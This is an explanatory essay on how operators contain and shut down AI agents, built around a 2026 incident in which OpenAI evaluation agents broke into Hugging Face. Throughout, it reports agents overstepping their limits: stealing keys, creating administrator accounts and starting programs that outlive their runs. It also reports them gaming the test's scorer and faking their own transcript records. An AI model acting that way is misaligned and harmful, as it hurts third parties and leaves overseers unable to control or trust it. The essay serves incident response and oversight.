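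The model itself had also changed. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the old message board and the unintended internet access existed. In a later review, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for improvising ways to communicate, which probably made the July message board more likely. If so, wiping the server removed the agents' notes but not their tendency to write them. This evidence comes from OpenAI's own retrospective review, and the outside researchers did not examine the training. The other 5% of agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so the tendency was not unique to the research model.

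Some OpenAI staff also already knew about the message board. An internal team had seen agents using one in late May, and the June 27 responders had seen it too. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board, or of the significance of agents communicating with one another, when they dealt with the compromised server. They therefore treated the problem as a break-in on one machine.

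A more thorough search of the old server would probably not have prevented the second incident. Keeping the evaluation stopped until somebody had explained the messages might have prevented it, although later agents could still have found the unknown flaw. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers similarly say better security controls alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

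### Two companies clean up the same intrusion

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On July 13 it locked the agents out, and it asked Modal, a cloud company, to close a customer's container that the agents had been using as a staging post. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that Hugging Face closed the original hole, removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The company had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution, and advised users to replace their access tokens.

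At that point Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they ran on, and it had to work out the extent of the intrusion from the traces they left. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions from logs the agents left in an outside code sandbox. Hugging Face used AI to sort through this material. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

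OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI received a monitoring alert about unusual activity on its own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Early on July 20, they shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster of machines.

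The responders found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with another outside company. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail because the request was how OpenAI found out that its agents were behind the breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account.

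OpenAI then had to find every copy of the research model. It reported that the workloads for that family of models were shut down by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On July 29 it announced no new intrusion but found one more checkpoint, a copy of a model saved at some stage of its training, still running with little traffic.

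### Listing everything the agents left

That last checkpoint shows why scoping matters for an AI shutdown too, since the list has to cover more than the run that set off the alarm. Accounts of the incident describe several kinds of leftovers, and each needs a different repair.

| What can remain | What happened in July 2026 | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| New runs | OpenAI resumed the evaluation on July 7 | Blocking all launches of the evaluation, as OpenAI did on July 20 |
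| Successor agents | An agent passed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and a much larger budget | Stopping every run of the model |
| Programs that outlive an agent | Agents set up "trip-wires" that sent information to the board after the agent had stopped | Finding the programs, or rebuilding the machines they run on |
| Credentials | Agents left behind a stolen signing key, and agents running on another model used it | Replacing the key |
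| Saved notes | When a reset returned an agent to an earlier state, its messages stayed on the board | Copying the board as evidence, then deleting it |
| Scripts on other companies' machines | A script on Hugging Face's machines checked for new commands every five seconds | Asking the owner of the machines to remove it |

The handover to a successor is the least familiar item, since human intruders do not usually write a complete file of notes for a stranger before they leave. In this case the newer agent read the file and went on to assign work to hundreds of other agents, so stopping only the first agent would have changed very little.

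### Cutting off all the agents together

Hugging Face could revoke its credentials, but it couldn't stop the agents, and an agent that is still running can treat a revoked credential as one more obstacle to its task. Wijk and colleagues describe what some of the remaining agents did after the lockout. One attributed an error message to an overloaded service and waited for it to recover. Another messaged the others that a token no longer worked. A third considered creating a replacement for an expired token.

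Stopping many runs at once had a larger but incomplete effect. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped together, including all the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended them. Activity on the message board fell sharply. Yet almost a day later, agents that were still running copied source code from Hugging Face. The credentials the coordinators had used were still on the board.

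On July 19, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to stop the runs after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from its cloud storage for passwords and keys. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. It also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and it is working on stopping evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

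That rule may matter more than better detection. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But staff did receive an alert on June 27, and they let the evaluation continue.

### Revoking credentials in the right order

On July 13, agents stole a signing key, similar to a SharePoint machine key, from the Artifactory server. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found the key and code for using it in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read, and made themselves administrators again. OpenAI notes that the agents could create new credentials whenever they needed them, so they didn't need to keep a hidden program on the server.

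The order of the repairs matters for the same reason as with a stolen krbtgt key. Suppose staff delete the 22 administrator accounts in the morning and replace the signing key in the afternoon. An agent still running at noon could use the old key to create another account. If staff stop the agents first, then replace the key and then delete the accounts, nothing is left that can create another. This is close to the order in CISA's SolarWinds plan, which begins by cutting the connection. OpenAI began stopping the runs before it removed the accounts, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment.

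Expiry dates offer little protection if they are too far off. On July 9 agents obtained Artifactory access tokens that were valid for a year, although the runs lasted days. An operator could tie each credential to one run, so that it expires when the run ends, but would still have to replace any other secrets the agents had read. The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool, and OpenAI does not report how many of the 956 it has replaced.

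### Checking saved state before a restart

A restart loads whatever the operator has saved, which in an AI system includes more than files. OpenAI handled the files well in the first clean-up by starting the new server empty and keeping the old storage for investigators. Within days, however, starting on July 9, agents altered the new server's stored copies so that a request for a trusted test program could have returned one that an agent controlled. OpenAI found no sign that any workload had loaded the agent's program, but a new run might have loaded it if staff had restarted the evaluation with that storage in place.

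A model checkpoint is saved state, like a backup. An operator that suspects a model learned a bad behavior in training can return to an earlier checkpoint, but it has to know when the behavior began. OpenAI's earliest confirmed case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to the server in 2026 was on April 20, and the first message to other agents was on May 12. OpenAI also found other kinds of cheating during training, so there may be no single date before which checkpoints are safe.

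### Verifying the shutdown afterwards

After the July 6 rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. This was good evidence that one route was closed but weak evidence that the agents were contained, and about 35 hours later an agent was online.

OpenAI now plans to use decoys and to test its controls continuously by having its own models try to break out of them. Both methods are better suited to unknown routes, although a model may miss the same flaws as another model of its kind.

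No outsider has published a check of the shutdown itself. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the published assessment by Wijk and colleagues covers the agents' behaviour only up to July 13. It excludes OpenAI's later clean-up and the July 19 compromise of OpenAI's own network. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read them. They warn that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

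Agents can also falsify the records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made one command appear in the record while another ran, though all the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. An operator that wants to verify a shutdown needs to know which logs an agent could have altered.

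A thorough shutdown can also hinder an investigation. OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it, so the researchers could not run it to see whether it would repeat its behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in such an incident. The same conflict has long existed between wiping a machine and preserving the evidence on it. Running the model for investigators on an isolated computer, under supervision, would be a reasonable compromise.

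### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that an AI agent's operator controls the computers it runs on. A company with a human intruder can cut its own internet connection but can't switch off the intruder's machine. OpenAI could end every run of its model, and an agent without a computer to run on can't look for another way in. The operator also has transcripts of what each agent did, often including its written reasoning, which human intruders don't provide. The operator therefore gains less from quietly watching an agent to find its footholds, and can usually stop it first and read the records afterwards.

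This advantage lasts only as long as the operator is in control. By July 19, agents had administrator rights over a cluster of OpenAI's machines and could start their own programs there. An operator in that position would have to cut the power or the network from outside the cluster, using accounts the agents had never been able to reach.

An agent also need not be hostile. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, since many could already produce the expected answers. On either account, the agents used their access to seek a better score and would have had little use for it once the test was over. In the cases the researchers saw, when the agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they considered the scorer and never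 the people in charge. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers describe an attempt to avoid being shut down.

An operator might ask a cooperative agent to list everything it has created, which would be pointless with an intruder. The list would be a useful start for scoping, but it would not prove that nothing was missing, particularly from a model whose agents had practised faking their own records.

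An AI shutdown also doesn't have to contend with an outside person who keeps trying to return. The nearest equivalent is the operator's next run. Nobody outside OpenAI reopened the way to the internet on July 8. OpenAI had started new agents, with the same model and similar tasks, in an environment that still had a hole in it. An ordinary victim who reconnects the network gives the intruder a chance to come back, whereas an AI developer who restarts the work creates the intruder again.

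What agents leave behind is less dangerous when nobody is looking for it, but it can still do harm. The agents that found the signing key on July 19 ran on a different model and had not taken part in the theft. During the intrusion, agents also put some of Hugging Face's private data and encrypted copies of its secrets in public repositories, where a criminal might have found them. Hugging Face had to replace those secrets whether or not OpenAI's agents were still running.

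### Copies and access beyond the operator's reach

OpenAI could shut down the research model because it had never released it. Staff moved the saved copies into restricted storage and removed the others they could find. This would not work for a model that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2, because its developer cannot switch off the copies that other people run. On July 16 Hugging Face could not say whether its attackers had used a downloadable model or one that a company ran as a service. If the model was downloadable, there might have been no operator who could stop the agents.

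Even a model that stays on its developer's computers can be hard to withdraw once customers depend on it. GPT-5.6 Sol was still running in August, when Wijk and colleagues used it for their analysis. OpenAI justifies keeping it in service by saying that the public version has safeguards the tested agents lacked. In OpenAI's own experiments, the standard instructions it gives the model in its products cut attempts to compromise other systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls similar experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company seems to have published a check of the result.

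Any operator will have trouble shutting down agents that have access to other companies' systems. In May, agents in another OpenAI run used login tokens they found in public to create a private dataset and two relay programs on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that these played any part in the July intrusion, but it does not say when they were removed. OpenAI can delete what is on its own machines, but only Hugging Face could cancel its own credentials, and only Modal or its customer could close the container there. An operator that wants a complete shutdown therefore has to tell each of these companies what its agents did and rely on them to finish the shutdown.
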